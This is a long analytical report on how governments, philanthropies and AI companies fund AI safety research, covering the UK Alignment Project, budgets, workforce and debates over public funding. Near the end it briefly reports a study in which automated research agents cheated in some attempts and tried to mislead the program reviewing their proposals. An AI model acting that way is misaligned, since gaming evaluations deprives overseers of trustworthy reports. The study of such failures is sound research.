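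Myers and Tham provide the only randomised evidence, which suggests that grant length and size matter little by themselves. Lotteries seem to attract different applicants, but nobody has shown that this brings in different ideas. The case for golden tickets, small grants, block funding and separate agencies still rests on argument and a few historical examples. The argument for separate agencies is perhaps the strongest, because if one agency makes a mistake, the others are still free to disagree.

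Lotteries could produce better evidence quite cheaply. Because the British Academy chooses at random among acceptable applicants, researchers could compare the later topics of winners and losers without worrying that the winners were better to begin with. This would show the effect of receiving a grant. To test the effect of the lottery itself, an agency would have to randomly assign competitions with equal budgets to either a lottery or ordinary ranking, then compare how concentrated the funded topics were. The National Science Foundation could test golden tickets in the same way, but it would have to follow the scientists for more than five years, since the Hughes investigators took almost that long to pull ahead.

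## Public funding of AI safety research: amounts, funders and topics

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some work on getting systems to do what people intend (alignment). Others study what happens inside a model (interpretability), make models harder to trick (robustness), or test what they can do (evaluation). Until 2023, private donors funded most of this work outside the AI companies. That year Britain put £100 million into a government taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute, and several other governments followed. By some counts governments have now committed more money than donors, but most government money goes to the governments' own institutes. Donors have funded considerably more of the research done elsewhere.

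### Companies and private donors

AI companies may well be the largest funders of AI safety research, but they probably spend most of that money on their own employees, and lists of grants leave that spending out. Their payments to outsiders are easier to see. BusinessToday's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports that Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week in the United States and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $125,000 for each fellow in the United States, before the cost of mentors and offices. The topics for safety fellows include interpretability, robustness and the welfare of AI systems themselves.

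OpenAI scheduled a similar fellowship to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and mentors, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset (Help Net Security, *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, 2026). Another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download (Thinking Machines Lab, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

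Outside researchers funded by a company do not necessarily get access to its newest models. OpenAI's fellows cannot use its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and publicly available services. The British institute, by contrast, tests leading models before their release.

The largest private donor has been Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, and between $28 million and $50 million in 2024, depending on how one counts. A single grant can distort these totals, as in 2017, when $30 million of the $43.2 million Open Philanthropy spent went to OpenAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, gave $5.5 million in 2020, $42.3 million in 2023 and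 $34.9 million in 2025.

Private funding can also disappear quickly. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange, announced about $160 million at its launch in 2022. It had paid out only $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants when the exchange collapsed that November.

Some newer donors choose narrow subjects. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. It expected to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised a decision within eight weeks (Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*).

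### The public programmes

Governments fund AI safety research in the same ways as medical research, but in different proportions. NIH spends most of its budget on outside researchers, whereas the main AI safety bodies are closer to government laboratories, and grants are a secondary part of their work.

| Programme | Amount | Dates | What the money buys | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m a year | Founded 2023 | Its own research and tests, plus grants | Misuse, safeguards, alignment, control |
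| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Announced 2024 | Outside projects | Risks to finance, health care and energy |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5m | From March 2025 | Outside projects | Cyber-attacks, misuse, human oversight |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | Over £27m | From July 2025 | Outside projects and computing | Alignment and control |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59m | From 2024 | A research programme | Mathematical guarantees of safety |
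| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20m | From 2023 | University grants | Safety of systems that learn from data |
| GARD (US) | $10m | Fiscal year 2024 | Defence research | Resistance to deceptive inputs |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10m | 2024 | Its own work | Testing and standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years | Its own work and some research funding | Safety research and evaluation |
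| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | Four years | Its own work | Evaluation and advice |
| EU AI Office | €9.1m | 2025 | Technical contracts | Evaluation of serious risks |

Most of these amounts are announced budgets, so final spending may differ. Two agencies in the table fund research well beyond AI safety: the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs Safeguarded AI, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs the programme on learning-enabled systems. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the NSF programme's $20 million.

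Britain's AI Security Institute is by far the largest of its kind. Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year and Australia's about A$7.5 million. At recent exchange rates, Britain spends more than ten times as much as Canada. The institute's *About* page lists over 100 technical staff, priority access to public supercomputers, and early access to companies' models.

Its budget will probably grow. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the British government pledged £240 million to the institute in its 2025 spending review, enough for about three and a half years at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, as concern grew about AI and cyber-attacks (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the government spread the extra £120 million over three years on top of the present budget, annual spending would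 rise by about 60%, to £106 million.

Grants are a much smaller part of the institute's work. Its first scheme supported 20 projects on threats to critical infrastructure and social systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The scheme cost at most £4 million. The Challenge Fund followed with £5 million (SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*). With the whole Alignment Project included, the total is at most about £36 million, a little over half of the institute's budget for one year, and other funders supplied part of it.

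The Challenge Fund required applicants to propose research that would not otherwise happen, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. This condition is meant to stop public money from replacing private money, although a funder can rarely check what an applicant would have done without the grant.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest example so far of a government trying to draw researchers from other fields into AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute opened it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and donors. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million (21%) from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

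The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The success rate was at most 7.5%, lower than the 11% at the National Institute of Mental Health in 2025. But because the process had two stages, most losing applicants didn't have to write a full proposal. About 59% of shortlisted applicants won.

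The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the steps:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest. Staff checked that they were eligible, then judged each idea by its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and by whether the team could deliver it.
2. Each shortlisted applicant worked for four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped to improve the proposal and its budget.
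3. A panel that excluded the assigned sponsors assessed the full proposals. Each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria.

The sponsors resemble the NIH programme officers who used to advise applicants, but they are more closely involved. Someone from economics or pure mathematics may have a useful idea but little sense of how it applies to AI, so four weeks of advice could turn a vague proposal into a good one. A sponsor can also steer an applicant towards the institute's view of the problem. Keeping sponsors off the final panel stops them from judging proposals they helped to write, but any steering will already have happened by then.

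OpenAI's involvement raises a similar concern, since the fund supports research into the risks of systems like those OpenAI builds. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said its money would not influence the selection process and would just let the fund support more projects. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers the grant. The rule letting each funder score proposals was set before OpenAI joined, so the company's promise matters more than the rule.

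The field is also small enough for advisers and grantees to overlap. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the grants. Under the published procedure, the board has no part in scoring, and excluding every group with a link to such a prominent researcher would be odd. But a young field has few experts without such links, so independent review is harder to arrange than in cancer research.

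Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The average would be £450,000 if the fund spent all £27 million on 60 projects, but the amount awarded may differ from the amount available in February. Recipients may also get computing credits and ongoing help from the institute's researchers.

The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. A university can cover a researcher's salary while it waits, but a small independent group may have to borrow. In exceptional cases the institute will consider one payment in advance. The milestones make these grants somewhat more like contracts than an ordinary NIH grant is, because a team that finds a better question halfway through has to renegotiate them.

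### Who won, and the missing second round

The institute highlighted three winning projects to show the portfolio's range. LawZero is building what it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help separate facts from opinions.

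The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember. Unlike a human employee, an AI can be made to forget something, which gives its designer another way to influence its behavior.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test whether this gives people more control over the result.

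The fund attracted two prominent economists, Bergemann and Morris, although established researchers are usually reluctant to change their research much for a grant. They may not have had to change much, because they are applying tools they already use to AI, which takes much less effort than learning to train large models. The AI Security Institute encouraged this by organising its research agenda as questions for separate disciplines (*Our priority research areas*). Only their later papers will show whether they keep working on AI.

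In February 2026 the UK government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". Researchers may have to look elsewhere for their next grant, although the institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

The delay matters most to the 740 or more unsuccessful applicants. Some had presumably spent time learning about alignment and could have returned with better proposals. Other researchers may have been waiting for the second round to apply for the first time. Doctoral students choosing a topic in 2026 could not tell whether the British government would fund alignment research again. The £120 million announced in October could pay for another round or for more staff.

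### Have governments overtaken philanthropy?

Governments replaced philanthropies as the main funders of AI safety research around 2023 by some ways of counting, but not by others.

Itemised grants and announced public programmes from 2005 to mid-2026 total about $764 million. Philanthropies account for $415 million, governments for $339 million and a joint fund of AI companies for $9 million.

In 2023, Britain announced a £100 million taskforce (about $125 million), and the NSF programme added $20 million. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $88 million that year. Government funding was well ahead, but only if one counts all of the taskforce's money in 2023. The taskforce could not have spent most of it by December.

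The cumulative comparison also depends on what one includes:

| Way of counting | Philanthropies ($ million) | Governments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants and announced programmes | 415 | 339 |
| The same, using Open Philanthropy's annual totals | 543 | 339 |
| As in the first row, without the national institutes' own budgets | 415 | 148 |
| As in the second row, plus Britain's £240m pledge of 2025 | 543 | 639 |

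Open Philanthropy's published annual totals add up to about $305 million, but its individually identifiable grants add up to only $177 million. Using the totals therefore widens the philanthropies' lead.

Leaving out the British, Canadian, Australian and American institutes' own budgets has a larger effect, reducing the total to $148 million. That sum consists of ARIA's programme, the Alignment Project, the two American research programmes and the European contracts. It still overstates government funding because it includes £5.6 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project and $5 million that Open Philanthropy gave to NSF's programme.

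But if the institutes' budgets do count, and Britain's 2023 taskforce money is included, its later pledge should also count. Adding that pledge, worth about $300 million at the same exchange rate, puts governments ahead. Some of it may overlap with the Alignment Project, but too little to reverse the result. The pledge also includes money that Britain has not yet spent. This seems safer than FTX's promise but is still subject to later budgets.

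A comparison of who employs AI safety researchers should include the institutes, since their staff do research. Grants and contracts better show whose preferences outside researchers have to consider when writing proposals, and philanthropies have provided nearly three times as much of this funding as public funders. Neither comparison includes companies' internal spending, which could exceed both public and philanthropic funding.

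### Which topics receive the money

Totals by topic are even less reliable. Sorting the same grants by subject puts interpretability funding at only about $1 million, which is almost certainly too low. A keyword search finds 657 preprints on mechanistic interpretability and closely related methods in 2025 alone. Spread over just those papers, $1 million would come to less than $1,600 each. It also would not cover the cost of nine Anthropic fellows.

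Interpretability funding is missing from the grant totals mainly because a grant often has no single topic. Donors give general support to organisations, which may spend it on several kinds of research. About $84 million of the total has no specific research topic, and another $326 million falls under "field-building", a category that includes large public programmes as well as fellowships. Some of that money must pay for interpretability. Companies also do much of this work themselves. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million from investors, but this is not counted among the grants because investors expect a return.

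The estimate for evaluation, by contrast, is probably too high. It is about $97 million, nearly all of it received in 2024 and 2025. But $76 million of this comes from counting the entire budgets of the Canadian, Australian and American institutes, along with the European contracts, as evaluation money, even though the institutes also do other work.

The programmes' descriptions are a better guide to what governments want. Public institutes clearly favour evaluation, which is unsurprising because governments need to know how dangerous a model is before deciding how to respond. An institute that companies trust with unreleased models can also run tests that most universities cannot.

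Public grants for outside researchers lean more towards theory than the companies' fellowships do. ARIA seeks mathematical guarantees of safety, and the Alignment Project funds work in fields such as cryptography and game theory. Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, stress the value of provable guarantees in their statements for the AI Security Institute. A company has less reason to fund a proof that may take ten years if it has to release a model in six months.

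OpenAI seems to have recognised this difference in its giving. It prefers empirical work for its fellowship, but said it was supporting the Alignment Project partly for research that would still matter if today's leading methods stopped working. A public fund can therefore attract company money for questions the company would be less likely to study itself.

### From safety to security and standards

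In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Later that year the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Canadian and Australian institutes have kept "safety" in their names.

In a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, linked the institute to the government's wider plans for growth and national security. He argued that Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing its risks. When the government announced the institute's new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. For a researcher who studies whether hiring software discriminates, this exclusion changed the institute's remit much more than the new name did.

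The name change had no such effect on alignment research. The institute launched the Alignment Project five months after it dropped "safety" from its name, and it still lists alignment and control among its subjects, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and societal resilience. It had also studied cyber-attacks under its old name, so its work changed less than the new name suggests.

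Security does seem to attract more of the newest money. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology industry's trade association, gives this breakdown of the AI security measures in the October 2026 budget:

| Measure | Amount (£ million) |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | 60 |

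At least 71% of this £415 million goes to countering biological and cyber threats, not counting the institute's own work on them. Much of that money will pay for defences rather than research, so the figure doesn't show that the spending came at the expense of alignment research. The allocation does suggest that arguments about existing threats persuade a finance ministry. Researchers who can describe a project as protection against hackers may now find it easier to win public money than those who study risks from systems that do not yet exist.

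### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, around 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical subjects. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these figures, the technical workforce grew by about 26% a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 750 by late 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's 100 or more technical staff would make up roughly a seventh of that number. The comparison is imprecise because some of them are engineers who build tests and computing systems, but few government bodies employ so large a share of any research workforce.

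A count of people at known AI safety organisations probably misses many academics. A search that counted each paper once found 351 AI safety preprints from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. If only 600 people had written the 2025 papers, they would have averaged more than six each, even with no co-authored papers. More likely, thousands of researchers now write an occasional paper on the subject, and some authors have started to describe ordinary work on reliable software as AI safety.

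The Alignment Project received 800 applications. If each came from a team of two, and few people joined more than one team, about 1,600 people were prepared to work on alignment, more than twice the estimated technical workforce. Many were presumably already in the field, while others would have moved from neighbouring subjects if they had won funding.

The field is tiny compared with medicine, where NIH supports more than 300,000 people, so even a modest programme can noticeably increase its size. If each of the 60 Alignment Project grants paid for two full-time researchers new to the field, the technical workforce would grow by 120, or about 16%. If those researchers had no further grants to apply for when the money ran out, the field could lose them just as quickly.

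## Would more public money broaden or narrow AI safety research?

Supporters and critics of public funding for AI safety mostly agree that it would bring more people into the field, but they disagree about what those people would study. Supporters expect it to bring in new disciplines and questions that companies neglect, while critics expect academics to take the money for work they were already doing.

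### The case that it would broaden the field

In January 2022, private donors paid for most AI safety research. That month, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Action* (Murphy, 2022), asked readers to help win money for the field from NSF, which had invited suggestions for topics to fund in 2023. Murphy quoted the researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who said that a coordinated group had earlier persuaded NSF to choose disinformation as a topic, which led to $9 million in grants. Dori-Hacohen expected an AI safety programme to draw in more researchers and to affect the field long after the grants ended.

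When machine translation lost its American funding, it also lost students and respect, so public money could plausibly bring both to AI safety. But Myers's work on NIH calls for proposals suggests that established professors would not move far from their current topics, so most of the new researchers would have to be students.

Dori-Hacohen's example also shows that a small, organised group can set a public agenda. Patients' groups have had similar success with NIH's calls on rare diseases. Researchers with a much narrower idea of safety could do the same.

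Other supporters want public money for research that companies have little reason to do. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) told a House committee that companies gain more from finding commercial uses for a model than from understanding its decisions, and that they can choose benchmarks that make their products look good. Watney, who co-founded the think tank Institute for Progress, proposed an interpretability project on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

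*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, makes a similar case. Companies will fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service because customers complain. They have less reason to study failures that arise when many AI agents interact, since it is unclear who would be liable.

Extra NIH grants led to more private patents, which suggests that public research can give companies something to build on. But a list of neglected subjects soon goes out of date. Companies now do much of the interpretability research, so a government that had committed to Watney's project in 2023 might be duplicating some of their work. Kraprayoon's proposal for an annual survey of progress and priorities would reduce this risk.

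Public money could also make researchers less dependent on AI companies. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out that alignment has commercial as well as safety value. They recommend that governments specifically support alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

Government researchers have already questioned a plan that AI companies may adopt. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise the idea of gradually handing alignment research to AI agents. Employees of an AI company might have published the same criticism, but they would have had more to lose.

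### The case that it would narrow the field

The commenter Larks replied to Murphy that donors already had more money than they had good applicants to fund. NSF's forms were long and its decisions took over six months, so the best safety researchers would probably stay with private donors. Larks feared that NSF's money would go mostly to academics in related fields who could present their existing work as safety research, and that NSF's reviewers would not understand the problem well enough to notice.

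In European health research, projects moved towards officials' priorities more than the resulting papers did, which gives some reason to worry about relabelling. In the medical school experiment with real proposals, evaluators who worked furthest from a subject gave its proposals higher scores. This supports Larks's concern about reviewers, but in an unexpected way, since reviewers from mainstream machine learning might be too generous to weak safety proposals rather than too hostile to good ones.

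Grant panels may also prefer measurable results, because a project that promises a better score on an established test is easier to defend than one that asks whether the test measures anything important. In medicine, a bad theory eventually produces treatments that fail in trials. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no equally safe check, because researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they have to rely on substitutes such as tests of honesty. If most grants rewarded progress on the same substitutes, the field could look productive while missing the real problem. Something like this happened at NIMH, where, by Thomas Insel's own account, biological research produced excellent papers but few benefits for patients.

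Another commenter, Habryka, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. He had spoken to several people in AI alignment and related organisations who had taken government money, and he believed all of them regretted it because it had distorted their research. He also thought agencies like NSF had derailed nanotechnology. He called this a very rough outline, named none of the recipients and gave no evidence about nanotechnology, so his comment only weakly supports such a strong conclusion.

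Larks and Habryka both based their arguments on private money being abundant. Habryka did not expect that to change within a few years. Larks added that if the big donors stopped giving, it would probably be because they had found good arguments against funding AI safety. Ten months later, FTX's collapse removed a major donor for reasons unrelated to the value of the research.

As a compromise, Murphy suggested that supporters could ask NSF to fund only a specific subject, such as mechanistic interpretability. This would make it harder to relabel unrelated work as safety research, but it would also concentrate the field. A broad call, like the Swedish one for "Software Intensive Systems", makes relabelling easier.

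National security could also narrow the field by making some research secret. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed government data centres cut off from outside networks, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Some sites would let academics study large models, which would widen access. Others would be top secret, and outsiders could not check their results, which might well be the most important. Britain's experience with a security focus is mixed. The Alignment Project began after the institute dropped "safety" from its name, but most of the newest security money is for biological and cyber threats.

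A large programme might also settle the field's methods before anyone knows which ones work. The committee that designed clinical psychology's curriculum in 1947 saw this danger, but the research doctorate kept its monopoly for more than twenty years. AI safety is growing so quickly that its first big training programme could train most of the field's future members.

### Where the comparison with mental health fails

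Clinical psychology and psychiatry survived the loss of training grants because hospitals hired their graduates and patients paid for treatment. AI safety researchers don't have paying patients and depend on companies, donors and a few government institutes for jobs.

Governments could create some demand for AI safety work by requiring independent tests of new models. But this would mostly create jobs for testers and do little for theorists, much as demand from hospitals helped turn a research degree into a qualification for practice.

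Companies can also outbid universities for researchers. Anthropic's fellowship pays at a rate of about $200,000 a year, which few universities could offer a doctoral student, so many people who train at public expense may leave for companies. They might still do useful safety research there, but the company would decide what they studied and published. American psychiatry had a similar problem when doctors left state hospitals for private practice.

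A researcher who wants to examine the newest AI model needs its owner's permission, whereas a psychologist could find patients to study in hundreds of hospitals. Most of the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used small models that anyone can download, and each attempt took about half an hour of training on one processor, which a university could afford. But another experiment used an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic could supply.

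Watney wants the government to give academics computing power and to work out rules for sharing models. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies would provide models and computing credits. In return, the companies would share in patent rights, and government-funded researchers would work on "their deployment challenges". The consortium might be the quickest way to get access, but it would reduce the independence that supporters hope public money will bring.

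### Training time and the pace of AI

A student who begins a six-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in about 2032, and by then AI may have changed so much that the student's specialty no longer matters. In 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation proposed that most of the new data centres serve as a "jobs program" for interpretability research, when researchers still did most of this work by hand. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to explain the individual units of an older model, GPT-2, but the explanations worked well for only about 1,000 of 307,200 units. By 2026, when a student who had started a doctorate in response to the proposal would be about halfway through, AI agents were designing and running alignment experiments themselves.

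The value of a doctorate depends on how long human researchers will have something to contribute. Suppose this period is equally likely to last three years or twenty. Someone who trains for six months can expect to contribute for 2.5 years in the first case and 19.5 in the second, an average of 11 years. Someone who contributes only after finishing a six-year doctorate would average seven years. If students are half as productive as graduates during their training, the average rises to about nine.

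A doctorate may still be the better choice if it makes someone much more capable, and it is worth more if AI progress slows. Since nobody knows how long the period will last, a funder has good reason to pay for both doctorates and shorter fellowships. Short fellowships also make it easier to reduce the number of trainees if the budget stops growing.

Agencies can also save time. In early 2022, NSF asked for ideas to help it choose topics for 2023, and applicants would then have had to wait for grant decisions. Kraprayoon recommends using NSF's existing schemes for small, fast grants. He reports that more than 10% of projects under an earlier scheme were linked to transformative results, but gives no comparable figure for ordinary grants. He also proposes a $40 million-a-year programme that would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and recruit other researchers for fixed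 terms to award small grants. It could start with $5–10 million.

### What automated researchers can do

AI agents may soon do some of the work that students now train for. In the Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. This shortage could be a reason to train more people or to automate the work.

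In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how far automation could go. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to correct in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and retrain the model. A separate program then scored the new model on three to five public tests:

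share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The study combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, rather than the 50% a simple average would give. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero overall.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had not seen and in larger models. Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

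An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working 6.4 hours each would cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. The $128 excludes the cost of training the small models.

The comparison favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as fair. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The study also concerns failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. An earlier version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had a bolder title, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

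The agents also narrowed their own search. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which came from the most influential earlier work. When the agents were limited to proposals that another AI model judged sufficiently novel, they did as well or better on the tests they were trying to improve. In a broader audit, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. A funder that asks only for the best score may therefore get hundreds of versions of one idea, whether people or agents do the work.

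These results weaken the case for spending six years training someone to improve scores on existing tests, but they give much less reason to stop training people who can discover new failures or design tests for them. Chen and colleagues expect humans to choose or build the tests, although they also suggest research that might automate parts of this work.

Giving an agent a human idea to start from did not improve its results, but all of these agents had access to a survey of earlier research. In one trial, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. This suggests the agents benefited from trained researchers' earlier work, though a single trial is weak evidence.

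Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research tasks that people cannot judge reliably, such as deciding which directions to pursue and whether a body of research is broad enough. An AI agent that learns from human approval may make exactly the mistakes that people fail to notice, and agents built on the same model may share blind spots. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but it could be 10% if they share the same blind spot.

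If this is right, automation makes people with good independent judgement more valuable. Bowkis and colleagues compare the future role of human researchers to that of a funding body judging the results of its grants. NIH's experience suggests such judging is hard even for experts, whose scores were poor at ranking the best medical proposals. Researchers usually develop their judgement by running experiments, so universities may need new ways to teach it if agents take over that work.

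### Company and philanthropic money

Critics of company funding think it already steers academic research. *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies have a financial incentive to speed up development and to prefer safety measures that also improve their profits. It calls for an independent organisation to fund researchers at universities and non-profits.

Historical evidence, such as the link between German research groups' funding and the source of their ideas, suggests this kind of influence but doesn't prove it. A company can also influence academics without rejecting anyone's conclusions, by offering computing power and model access for some subjects, which gives researchers a reason to choose them.

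The automation study illustrates the problem. The work took place during Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic also sells the model that did the research, so it would naturally like to know whether the model can replace expensive researchers. But Chen and colleagues also reported results less flattering to the company, including cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Some agents tried to mislead the program reviewing their proposals. A company's influence over the choice of topic doesn't necessarily make the results untrustworthy.

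Companies can also influence public programmes. Watney wants technical leaders from industry on review panels because they may notice practical problems that academics miss. He also suggested that NSF bring other funders together to expand OpenAI's $1 million in cybersecurity grants, which he considered far too small to shape research. Both ideas would bring in expertise, but they would also give companies more say in which outside researchers get money.

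Larks praised philanthropic donors for their knowledge of the field, simple applications and quick decisions. A researcher could confidently build a career on money from a single donor, but would then have a strong reason to agree with that donor. If the main donors rely on the same small group of advisers, their separate budgets will do little to protect unpopular ideas.

Public money would broaden AI safety research most if people other than the existing funders decided how to spend it. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the NSF's programme on learning-enabled systems may have helped a funder inexperienced in the field, but two funders who share a programme make one set of choices instead of two.

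### A programme both sides might accept

Supporters want public money to bring in new people and pay for neglected research. Larks's main condition was confidence that grantmakers would understand the problem. These aims are compatible, and the following rules would partly meet both.

| Rule | What supporters would gain | Which criticism it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fund people and let them change topic | Researchers from other disciplines | Researchers distort projects to fit a call |
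| Offer short fellowships as well as doctorates | More researchers within a year | Public funding is too slow |
| Use short applications, judged by safety specialists and outsiders | Better academic standing | Reviewers do not understand the problem |
| Limit each approach's share of the money | Money for theory and unpopular ideas | One approach becomes standard too early |
| Provide computing and model access without company control of topics | Independence from companies | Companies set the academic agenda |

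If no approach could receive more than 30% of the money, the concentration index across approaches could not exceed 0.28. Applicants could get around the limit by describing similar projects as different approaches, so independent specialists would need to classify the projects. Industry experts could advise on practicality without scoring projects.

There is little direct evidence that most of these rules work, so an agency should start with a modest programme and measure what its researchers go on to study. It should also promise to honour existing grants if its priorities change. Otherwise, researchers would have little reason to use their freedom to pursue a question that might take five years.

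Some supporters and critics would still disagree. The Foundation for American Innovation wants the government to build models far more powerful than companies can currently justify building, so that researchers can study their dangers early. Habryka worried that even prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI could encourage a race to build it, though he said his views were unsettled. A programme that studied only existing models would avoid the most obvious conflict, but it would not provide the early warning the foundation wants. Habryka might still prefer no programme at all.
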